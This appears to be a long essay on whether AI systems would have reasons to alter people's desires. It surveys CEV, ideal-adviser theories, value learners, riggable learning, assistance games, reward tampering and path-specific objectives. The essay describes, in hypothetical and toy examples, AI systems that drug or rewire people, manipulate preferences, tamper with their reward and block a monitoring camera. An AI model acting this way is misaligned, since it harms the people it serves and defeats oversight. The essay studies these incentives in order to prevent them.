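Philosophers who write about wellbeing and changing desires have mostly considered people's decisions about their own lives. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who knows she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that what she ought to do for her own sake does not depend on how she would feel about either life if she were not leading it.

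This is plausible for marriage, but it rules out a natural complaint about rewiring. The woman in the earlier example wanted to live by the sea until the machine made her want to stay in her armchair. If nobody had touched her brain, she would have been appalled at the idea of the armchair, but on Bykvist's view that reaction is irrelevant to how good the armchair life would be for her. Only her feelings during the armchair life count, and those might be a brief dread followed by decades of contentment.

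Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a compromise in which one decides by a weighted average of what one's past, present and future selves value. Suppose the woman's present self gets weight *w* and her later self gets the rest, 1 − *w*. If she moves to the coast with her desires intact, both selves rate the result at 8, so the average is 8. If the machine rewires her, her present self rates life in the armchair at 0 and her later self rates it at 8, so the average is 8(1 − *w*). The coast therefore scores higher as long as her present self has any positive weight.

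This breaks the tie that a moving target left, but only if the machine can't strengthen the desire it creates. If it gives her a desire of strength 20 for the armchair, the average is 20(1 − *w*), which is more than 8 whenever *w* is below 0.6. Capping every self's rating at 10 lowers that threshold to 0.2. Even so, if each day of her life gets equal weight, her one day of wanting the sea counts for almost nothing against thirty years in the armchair.

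A defender of averaging could give less weight to later selves who have little in common with the present one, so the woman's thoroughly rewired self might count for very little. This would protect her less from gradual rewiring than from sudden rewiring if the weights depended on how closely each day's self resembled the previous day's, since each change could be small. The averaging method also need not suit machines, because Bykvist and Pettigrew are concerned with what it is rational for someone to do with her own life. Neither proposes letting an outsider shape her later selves and then count their satisfaction as a success.

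Averaging also requires ratings from different selves to share a scale. One practical objection is that the later self's rating may be unavailable when it is needed, because some experiences, as L. A. Paul has argued, change people so deeply that they cannot know in advance how they will value the result. In reply to readers who think Bob's numbers are wrong, Carroll and colleagues argue that his present and later selves could keep making their ratings more extreme without end. If Bob truly dreaded conversion and rated it at minus one million, enough to outweigh everything the conspiracy theorist would later enjoy, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings to match.

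### Giving every self a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, avoids comparing scales. Let EU_θ(π) be the total rating that a policy π can expect if one version of the person, θ, rates every step. The AI may follow π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

so each version compares the policy with inaction on its own scale, and a single objection is enough to rule the policy out. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it could not improve for any version without making it worse for another, which is what economists call Pareto efficiency.

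In some cases, this lets the AI do something useful. Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and she will be glad to have whichever career the AI encourages her to choose. The two possible future Taylors disagree about which career is best, but both of them, and the Taylor who is still undecided, think either career would be better than staying stuck. The AI may therefore push her towards either one.

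Agreement like this is rare in the other examples. The AI can't nudge the woman on the sofa, because she objects while she is tired. Derek's AI leaves him alone, which seems right, but it would also have to leave alone a man who hated the idea of giving up drink, even if he would have been grateful once he had given it up.

The veto also extends to versions of a person that only the AI's own interference could produce. Suppose an AI could either turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or teach him to check his sources. The conspiracy theorist's objection would block the lessons even if the AI never created him. The more ways an AI has of changing someone, the more of these vetoes it faces. The machine in Muehlhauser and Helm's argument could make anyone hate anything, so for every helpful act, some possible version of the person would object, and the machine could do nothing.

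If the AI is rated by versions of a person that it can create, it has a reason to create versions that give high ratings. If the ratings come from a version it cannot alter, it may keep the person from outgrowing old desires, or serve those desires at the expense of who the person has become. If every version must agree, the AI is often not permitted to do anything. This is why Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they examine either lead to influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be practical.

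Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples and assume that the AI already knows how every version of a person would rate everything. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. They also suggest letting people rate changes in themselves as well as the AI's actions. Bob could then object to being converted, and not only to what he is shown. Such ratings are close to Parfit's global preferences, and would help as long as the AI did not change those preferences.

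Even a better formula would treat Bob and the woman on the sofa alike if it used only the ratings, because their ratings are identical. A reason for the AI to treat them differently must come from something else, such as how the change comes about or what it does to the person.

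## Aiming at what people would want on reflection

If Bob knew the facts behind the conspiracy stories, he would probably stop believing them and lose interest. But the woman on the sofa could learn everything about exercise and still be glad of the nudge. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend serving people's idealised desires as a remedy, and this approach can use that difference.

Muehlhauser and Helm start from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Ryan has lost all sexual desire for his wife since a brain injury and wishes he still had it. Since people would change some of their desires if they could, Muehlhauser and Helm suggest serving the desires people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired their desires through processes they approve of. The last condition counts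 against rewiring people, because few would approve of a machine altering their brains to make their desires easier to satisfy.

### From ideal advisers to a goal for a machine

Philosophers call theories of this kind ideal preference or full-information theories. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) opens with examples that show their appeal. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns it holds poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

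Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Someone who wants to be a doctor only because his parents admired doctors might stop wanting it after picturing the work clearly.

In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person, which philosophers call an ideal adviser, would want the actual person to want. His reason was that the informed version's own desires may not suit the actual person. A woman who plans to see a film needs to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look. In 1989, David Lewis argued that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is good if we would value it after imagining it as fully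 as we can. On his account, a person can desire cake without valuing it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned the idea into a goal for an AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decides on box A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. To find humanity's volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed their views together.

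The third condition does more than correct mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would then leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

The word "coherent" refers to agreement among these extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky would count how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop and call a programmer. He meant this as a first procedure, which humanity's volition could then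 replace with something better.

### What reflection could repair

Reflection might reduce both the incoherence and the conflict that gave the machine a reason to change people's desires. The man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea may settle on one drink when someone points out that his preferences are circular. Some conflicts also rest on factual mistakes. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires might converge somewhat if both learned that neither exists. The example assumes atheism, but a believer could construct a similar one that doesn't.

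The two tennis players, however, aren't mistaken about anything, and both would still want to win after reflection. If a third of the 3,000 conflicting desires in the worked example rested on errors, reflection would let the machine meet 18,000 desires instead of 17,000, still fewer than the 20,000 it could meet by rewiring everyone.

The better argument for idealised desires holds even if people would not come to agree. Hardly anyone who thought about it carefully would choose to lie contentedly on the ground for life, so that outcome would be a failure for a machine whose goal was to satisfy the reflective desires people had before it influenced them. Idealising also helps with cases where the plain fixed target failed. Derek longed to be a poet without knowing that he would hate the life, but a fully informed Derek would know. Charlie's chatbot would have to consider what he would think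 of his unhealthy habits of thought after examining them, not just whether he approves of them now.

The same goes for whole societies. Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A machine that locked in their desires would have preserved this prejudice, but one that extrapolated them might have arrived at the view later generations held.

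The mathematician Olle Häggström suggests in *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014) that reflecting on what we want might not lead to any future we would accept. He thinks we reject a future of lying in bed with electrodes in our pleasure centres because it leaves us nothing to strive for, so we want a future in which something is missing. But a future that supplies the missing thing must be better, or that thing wasn't worth striving for. Repeating this step might lead back to the electrodes, in which case no future would be good enough. One of his readers replied that the good may lie in the whole sequence of choosing a goal, meeting obstacles and reaching it. This seems right about many goals. A climber, for example, wants to climb the mountain, so a helicopter ride to the summit would not give her what was missing.

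### Where the extrapolation starts

All of this assumed that the machine consults people as they were before it altered them. Write E(θ) for the cognitive state that a person in state θ would reach through some chosen procedure of reflection. In the notation used earlier, the machine could maximise either of these totals:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; E(θₜ))

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; E(θ₀))

The first total extrapolates from the person as they are at each step, including after the machine has changed them, while the second always extrapolates from a record of the person at the start.

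With the first total, the machine is still rewarded for rewiring people if their new desires survive reflection. If it persuaded the woman who wanted to live by the sea that the sea had dried up, full information would undo the change. But if it gave her a basic desire to sit still, full information would not remove that desire, because it would not rest on a mistake. The machine could also make her want to have the desire, which would then pass Lewis's test as well as Brandt's. Requiring desires to survive reflection makes rewiring harder but does not remove the reward for it. In the worked example, if making the new desires survive reflection doubled the units needed per person from 30 to 60, rewiring would still take fewer than the 85 needed to serve present desires.

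With the second total, the machine can't change E(θ₀) by doing anything to the woman, so altering her desires does not in itself raise the total. This is closer to what defenders of extrapolation have in mind. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a later blog post by Muehlhauser and a co-author who went by crazy88, quotes a description of Yudkowsky's plan in which our volition is to "be extrapolated once and acted on". In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of an independent AI trying to satisfy a volition outside itself. In his design, the volition would be the function that makes the AI's decisions, so there would be no separate score for the AI to raise by changing people.

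Even so, that function needs people as its input, which Yudkowsky saw as a difficulty. He wanted the extrapolation to predict and protect what people will later value, but its output would be one of the main influences on those values. In 2004 he was still working out how to order the steps to avoid an infinite regress.

Using an earlier record avoids the regress, but the result then depends heavily on the date of the record and the procedure for reflection. Privileged reward put the same burden on the designer. A record taken after people have spent ten years with persuasive chatbots will include any basic desires that the chatbots instilled. The procedure matters because a person's conclusions might depend on which arguments she met first. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, and he doesn't mind as long as each leads to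 a good place to live.

He also considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. This might prevent a disaster, but a judge from 1800 might well have rejected the world of 2000.

Like any fixed target, an earlier record of desires seems to ignore changes that people later make for themselves, even if the woman came to prefer her armchair without any interference. A defender can answer that her earlier self, on reflection, would have wanted the machine to respect changes that came from her own experience, but not from surgery. This explains why a fixed starting point need not lock her into her earlier desires. But the machine would have to work out which influences she would accept, and many cases are less clear than surgery.

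### Objections to ideal advisers

David Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisers in 1994, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask whether these objections also count against extrapolating one person's volition. The first is that there are too many voices. A woman's fully informed self at twenty and her fully informed self at sixty may give conflicting advice, and choosing one looks arbitrary.

Sobel also questions how an adviser could become fully informed. He holds that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's judgement of another. A former politician, for example, might be unable to experience a hermit's life as a hermit does. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forgetting each one before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a hermit's life as an ex-politician may be quite unlike having lived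 it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who had known a far richer existence might decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose a parliament in reply, an idea they adapt from Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade votes. This gives a way to combine the voices without any member having to live every life. They admit that the last objection may still hold, and that no member could compare every possible life. A parliament also brings back the problem of the starting point, because if versions that began after the AI's interference can hold seats, the AI can fill the parliament with people who like lying on the ground.

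They add that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of what is good for someone, whereas a philosophical theory has to define it correctly in every case. This weakens objections based on rare cases, but it is less reassuring when the machine is as powerful as a Golem Genie, which would apply any error in the estimate to everyone.

In comments on the post, Yudkowsky suggested to Sobel that the adviser who finds ordinary life not worth living is judging it as a loss from a higher position, and that people typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Judgements that shift with one's position are inconsistent, so the extrapolation would have to convert them into judgements about outcomes, and the adviser would then no longer see an ordinary life as a loss.

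He also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would use his present values to judge his future experiences and to decide how much it matters to satisfy desires he doesn't yet have. This rules out both Parfit's addictive drug and the machine's rewiring. But as Sobel pointed out, someone relying on his present values may be wrong about a life he has never tried.

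Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why anyone should listen to a fully informed self. According to Norlin's (1995) review, part of her argument is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) explains a further objection, that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Muehlhauser and Helm's example of Anthony, a sociopath who has read about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others, shows the problem. If an informed Anthony kept his present motives, he might recommend cleverer ways of being selfish. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the theory can include them. Yudkowsky's condition about the people we wish we were also takes ideals into account, but neither approach settles how much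 weight to give Anthony's one wish against everything else he wants.

### Reading values from the brain

Extrapolation needs a set of values to start from, and people's choices are an unreliable guide to their values. Muehlhauser and Helm propose looking for them in the brain, and distinguish two ways it assigns value to an action. Model-free valuation works by habit, so an action that was followed by a reward becomes more likely, even if circumstances have changed. Model-based valuation represents what different actions would lead to, and guides deliberate pursuit of a goal.

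Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that competition between decision systems in the brain might explain why people choose inconsistently, and that one of these, the model-based system, may contain a hidden, consistent utility function. An earlier method by Nielsen and Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm would instead use neuroscience to predict when habit overrides the model-based system, and correct for it. If a commuter who has moved house absent-mindedly drives to her old address, their method would ignore the drive and record that she wants to get to her new home.

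This works for the commuter, but a person wouldn't necessarily endorse a desire just because it is model-based. A smoker who plans a route to the only shop still open is using a model of the town to get something he may wish he didn't want. Another man may walk past the cake shop out of a habit he is glad to have. Planning can show how to reach an outcome without showing whether it is worth wanting. Muehlhauser and Helm also report that learning in the dopamine system continually adjusts both kinds of valuation. A machine that altered that system could therefore alter the values they hoped to read.

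Later neuroscience gives the proposal limited support. Much of the human evidence for two systems comes from a task in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that with better instructions, people's choices in this task looked almost entirely model-based, so some of what had looked like habit may have been confusion about the rules. This supports the idea that people plan, but weakens the case for explaining their inconsistency by habit. In the same year, Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued that the two-way division is too simple to describe how brains learn. Neither paper shows that people have a consistent utility function.

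Muehlhauser and Helm also leave open whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and whether the machine would keep them as it improved itself. They ask whether anyone could run the extrapolation without doing unacceptable harm. A simulation accurate enough to predict a person's reflections might be someone with moral claims, and a parliament would contain many such simulations. Yudkowsky would start with the values of everyone now alive and use the result to decide whether to include chimpanzees. He argues against extrapolating each individual separately, using the example of a six-month-old, whose mind may contain no wish to become an adult human.

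### Recent criticism

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objected that any machine that decides humanity's fate violates self-determination, however well it understands us. Yudkowsky had hoped the outcome would be a few background rules that people could learn and live by, which partly answers the objection. More recent critics doubt that humanity has a single volition to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help us discover. It describes a story of Yudkowsky's as ending with religious fundamentalists and an atheist agreeing on a single extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's text, though, they agree only on a procedure, and the fundamentalists still expect it to prove them right.

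*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a precursor and shares its distrust of current wishes, but doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also accepts an idealised target, but objects to keeping what people would want as the final test, because an AI would then deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of benevolent deception. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no volition can override. The rules would have to protect the woman in the armchair, since honesty alone wouldn't stop a machine from telling her exactly what it was about to do to her brain and then doing it.

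*Constructive Alignment* (2026) poses the most awkward challenge to using an earlier record. It argues that people have preferences at several levels and partly construct them through interaction, including with AI. A record made at one moment may therefore misrepresent someone's longer-term commitments. If the argument is right, there may also be no settled fact, when the record is made, about what the woman would want after reflection. Her conclusions would depend partly on whom she talked to and what they asked her, and the designer would have to choose those conversations for her.

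## Having the AI learn preferences without a reason to alter them

In practice, the AI itself would probably hold many of those conversations with her. If its goal depends on how they turn out, and some desires are easier to satisfy than others, it has a reason to steer her towards the easier ones.

The risk that an AI would change people's desires makes value loading harder. A programmer who writes "satisfy people's desires" directly into a utility function risks the rewiring that Muehlhauser and Helm predicted. If the machine instead learns what people want, the programmer doesn't have to write the goal down, but the machine then gets its goal from people's brains and behaviour, which it can alter. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this problem, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Other researchers have tried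 several other ways to remove the AI's reason to interfere.

We can compare them with a small example. Suppose the AI knows that the woman wants either to live by the sea or to stay in her armchair, and thinks these equally likely. Satisfying her desire adds 8 points and moving her subtracts 5, so moving her scores 3 if she wants the sea and −5 if she wants the armchair. Leaving her where she is scores 8 if she wants the armchair and 0 if she wants the sea. The AI can ask her what she wants without losing points, and she will answer truthfully. It can also give her a drug that makes her want the armchair, which subtracts 1 point, and ask her afterwards.

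### Value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that he called a value learner, which starts out unsure of its utility function and has a rule for learning it from experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent considers every possible future history of its actions and observations. It weighs each one by how likely its action makes that history, and by the utility functions it would then believe in. In symbols, it picks the action *a* with the largest value of

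Σ P(*h* | *a*) × Σ P(*U* | *h*) × U(*h*)

where the first sum runs over histories *h* and the second over utility functions U.

Whether this agent drugs the woman depends on P(*U* | *h*), the rule for learning from a history. Under one rule, her final answer determines the goal, whatever led her to give it. Another rule treats her answer as evidence of what she wanted before the AI acted. An answer given under the drug is then worthless as evidence, because she would have said "armchair" whatever she had originally wanted.

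| What the AI does | Score if her final answer settles the goal | Score if her earlier desire settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks her and does as she says | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Leaves her without asking | 4 | 4 |
| Drugs her, asks, and leaves her | 7 | 3 |

A value learner that follows Dewey's formula can have a strong reason to drug her or none at all, depending on its learning rule, so the designer has to get that rule right.

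Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it learns. They imagine a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker, which has a reward of 10, and the father will say doctor, which has a reward of 1. A child who already knows what each parent will say learns nothing by asking, and can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

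They also show that an agent with a riggable process may do things that are worse according to every reward function it is considering. For example, drugging the woman and leaving her in the armchair scores 7 if she wanted the armchair and −1 if she wanted the sea, while leaving her there undrugged scores 8 or 0. The drug loses a point either way, but the AI uses it because it makes the higher-scoring goal certain.

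Keeping the average fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the point will depend on white winning, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still benefits from switching, since losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

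The stronger condition they recommend is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends on facts outside the agent's control and the agent's experience is only evidence about those facts:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

Here μ is a way the world might be, and the sum runs over all of them. If the two parents always agree, for instance, asking either one reveals what both think. In the table, the rule based on the woman's earlier desire is uninfluenceable. However, somebody has to decide which fact the AI is trying to discover, and choosing what she wanted at one earlier time sets a fixed target, which risks lock-in.

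### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on how the person's preferences rate the outcome, but only the person knows what those preferences are. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell built a general approach to AI on this idea. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

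If the woman's preference is a fixed fact that the AI doesn't know, using the drug lowers the AI's score from 5.5 to 3, because it subtracts a point and destroys the information in her answer. The AI's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to keep her honest and clear-headed. Russell also warned in the book that a system rewarded for clicks might do well by making people's tastes more predictable instead of catering to them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use this example to motivate their own proposal in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. That system has a reason to interfere because it is rewarded for clicks regardless of what people wanted beforehand.

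In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) classify assistance games as "direct learning", an approach in which the AI needs a model of how a person's behaviour depends on her preferences. The AI can't learn this model from data alone, because it never observes the preferences, so the designer has to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested assuming that people usually choose what they prefer, with some random error. A drugged person doesn't fit this assumption. If the woman took the drug by accident, an AI using that model would believe her answer and leave her in the armchair.

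Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI may also go too far to get information, for example by interrogating someone by force. In the woman's case, knowing her desire raises the AI's expected score from 4 to 5.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 points to find out. If its score left out her distress, it would choose a brutal interrogation that lowered the score by only 1 point.

The main difficulty is that people's preferences change. If the designer treats the woman's preference as fixed, the AI has no reason to alter it. If the designer allows it to change and scores the AI by her preference at each moment, the drug is worth 7 again. Calling the AI's task an assistance game doesn't specify which version of her the AI should assist.

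Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues made assistance games work on a larger scale in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where a person could have any of more than 10^400 goals. Participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with its help. This is good evidence that an AI can act usefully while unsure what someone wants. But each participant had a set design to build, so the assistant could not score better by making them want a simpler house.

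### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt and colleagues study a wider problem that they call reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Wireheading and manipulating the people who train the agent are both forms of it. They illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly. An ordinary agent steps on them until it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

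One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by the reward function it has now. If R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*) is the reward for state S*ₜ* under the reward function Θ*ₜ* in force at time *t*, an agent choosing at time *k* maximises

Σ R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₖ*) instead of Σ R(S*ₜ*; Θ*ₜ*)

Suppose the woman has told the AI that she wants to be by the sea. Judged by that desire, drugging her and leaving her in the armchair scores −1, because she gets nothing she wants and the drug subtracts a point. Moving her to the sea scores 3.

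This can still lead to lock-in. Suppose a friend might persuade her to stay. An AI that expects to follow her new wishes, but judges that future by her present ones, has a reason to keep the friend away. On the grid, an agent that plans this way avoids the user, keeps its mistaken reward function and gathers rocks.

Everitt and colleagues describe another version of the agent, which plans as if it would always follow its present reward function but switches to the new one when the function changes. It therefore has nothing to gain by preventing the change. On the grid, it gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the tiles. Likewise, the woman's AI would start arranging the move without interfering with her friend, and would stop if she changed her mind.

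Another option is for the AI to maximise the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some safe policy, such as asking the woman a neutral question and doing nothing else. Drugging her would not change that reward function. But as with the natural shifts reward, the AI might ignore a change of mind it had helped cause, such as one prompted by something she learned during the move.

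The AI could also leave her desire alone and give her a headset that showed the sea. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input to the reward function. Their remedies include basing the reward on the AI's beliefs about the world, so that an AI that knew she was still at home would get no reward for the headset. This works only if those beliefs are accurate and the reward function can interpret them correctly.

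Their results for these agents assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. That assumption is reasonable for a program on a computer, although they mention that an agent might change its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. It's much less reasonable for a person's desires, because what the woman wants affects what she does, and the AI can use that.

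Suppose a different drug, which also takes 1 point off the score, would make her so desperate for the sea that she did most of the packing herself, reducing the points lost to moving from 5 to 2. An AI that judged its plans by her original desire would score 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 with the drug and only 3 without it, so it would drug her to get her something she already wanted.

### Path-specific objectives

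Farquhar and colleagues designed path-specific objectives for parts of the world they call delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate interference. People's political beliefs may be an example, since it could be unethical for a designer even to rank them. The aim is to give the AI no reason to push people's desires in any direction, rather than to teach it which desires people should have.

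They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One chain of arrows runs from the AI's action to the woman's location and on to the score. Another runs from its action to her desires, and from there to the score, either directly or through what she does. The AI can use her desires as a means to a higher score only if there is a chain of the second sort. When calculating the score of each action, Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows from the AI's action to her desires. The AI chooses the action *a* that maximises the expected value of

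U(*a*, Z_default)

where Z_default is how her desires would develop if the AI took some default action instead.

With this objective, the AI has no reason to use the drug that makes her pack. It calculates the result as if the drug had left her desires unchanged, so she wouldn't do any extra packing. The plan therefore scores 8 − 5 − 1 = 2, while moving her without the drug scores 3.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path. The agent earns 1 point for taking the long path and 10 for pushing the person into a river and taking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, but an agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long path.

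The second agent still responds to changes it didn't intend. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43. The same flexibility would help the woman if her friend talked her into staying. The AI would accept her new desire and leave her at home, whereas an AI with a fixed target might make her want the sea again. But if the AI had changed her mind by accident, it would accept that too and have no particular reason to undo the damage.

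The designer must also work out how her desires would have developed by default. They could simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule for how desires usually drift, or assume her desires stay as they are now. Path-specific effects over several steps generally can't be measured by experiment, because nobody can observe how the woman would behave if she took the drug but her desires stayed the same, so the calculation requires a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

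### Changes that happen as side effects

Cutting the arrows changes how the AI calculates its score, but its actions still affect the woman. Suppose it can move her while losing only 4 points instead of 5 by using a sedative that happens to destroy her love of the sea. A path-specific objective scores this plan as if she still loved the sea, so the plan gets 8 − 4 = 4 points, while the careful move gets 8 − 5 = 3. The AI would choose the sedative and move her to a coast she no longer cared about. An AI with a moving target would avoid this particular mistake, because destroying her love of the sea would lose it the 8 points.

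Farquhar and colleagues state that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They tested this in a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, where people became more interested in whatever the service showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' tastes without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still changed, even when the service chose articles at random. They changed faster when it recommended accurately, because accurate recommendations showed people more of the same thing.

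Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that removing an AI's incentive to change people's preferences can still lead to something worse than random drift in those preferences. They consider a mobile game in which an AI matches new players against stronger ones who carry a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, blames the lack of a sword, and buys one. To remove the AI's incentive to change the player's opinion of the sword, a designer could have it predict purchases as if that opinion had not changed. This works if the opinion is independent of everything else the match affects, such as the player's knowledge of the game. If the two are correlated, an AI that changes the player's knowledge to increase sales may change their opinion as well. In the comments on the post, a researcher from the team whose method they had criticised agreed that removing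 the incentive does not protect people from side effects. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than that, because an AI could learn to behave as if it were manipulating people's opinions on purpose.

The method can still do some good, as another reader showed with the example of a website that suggests five posts in a row. A visitor leaves after the first post they don't click on. They click on each cat post with a probability of 50%. They click on a first panda post with a probability of only 40%, but if they do, they become a panda enthusiast and click on all the rest. Five panda posts would get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 1. An AI that ignored its effect on the visitor's opinions would predict only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it would show the cat posts. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the AI would change them whatever it showed.

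In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to plan only one step ahead, and had an overseer judge how useful each step was likely to be later. In one test, an agent could earn extra reward by first blocking a camera that was monitoring it. Ordinary training taught agents to cheat this way, and the new method largely prevented it. For the woman's AI, a drug that helped it only at a later step would bring no reward unless the overseer approved of it. Like other shortsighted systems, though, such an agent could still gain from manipulation that brought an immediate reward.

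### What behaviour cannot reveal

In the example so far, the woman answers truthfully unless the AI drugs her. If her answers might be false even when she isn't drugged, the AI has to work out what she wants from what she does. Suppose she spends every evening reading advertisements for seaside cottages but never contacts a seller. She may want to live by the sea and keep putting it off, or she may enjoy daydreaming about it but hate the idea of moving.

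Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty goes much deeper than a shortage of data. They describe a person by a reward function R, which covers what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. If π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, then a pair (*p*, R) fits her behaviour if

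*p*(R) = π

Any reward function satisfies this equation when paired with a suitable planner. An AI could therefore know exactly what the woman would do in every situation and still not know what she wants.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd pairs come out close to the shortest possible:

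| How the woman makes decisions | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She acts as she does whatever her desires are | Nothing |
| She always takes the action that she values most | To do exactly what she does |
| She always takes the action that she values least | To avoid everything she does |

Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to produce all of it, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour itself. Each of these absurd pairs needs only a few more lines than that program. A sensible description would also have to include her actual biases, such as how much she procrastinates and about what. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but they offer the claim as a conjecture.

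Simplicity provably can't distinguish a sensible description from its reverse. If the woman wants the sea and is moderately good at getting what she wants, she behaves exactly as she would if she wanted to avoid the sea and were moderately bad at getting what she wants. Reversing both the desire and the skill adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes her. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible description was a single symbol.

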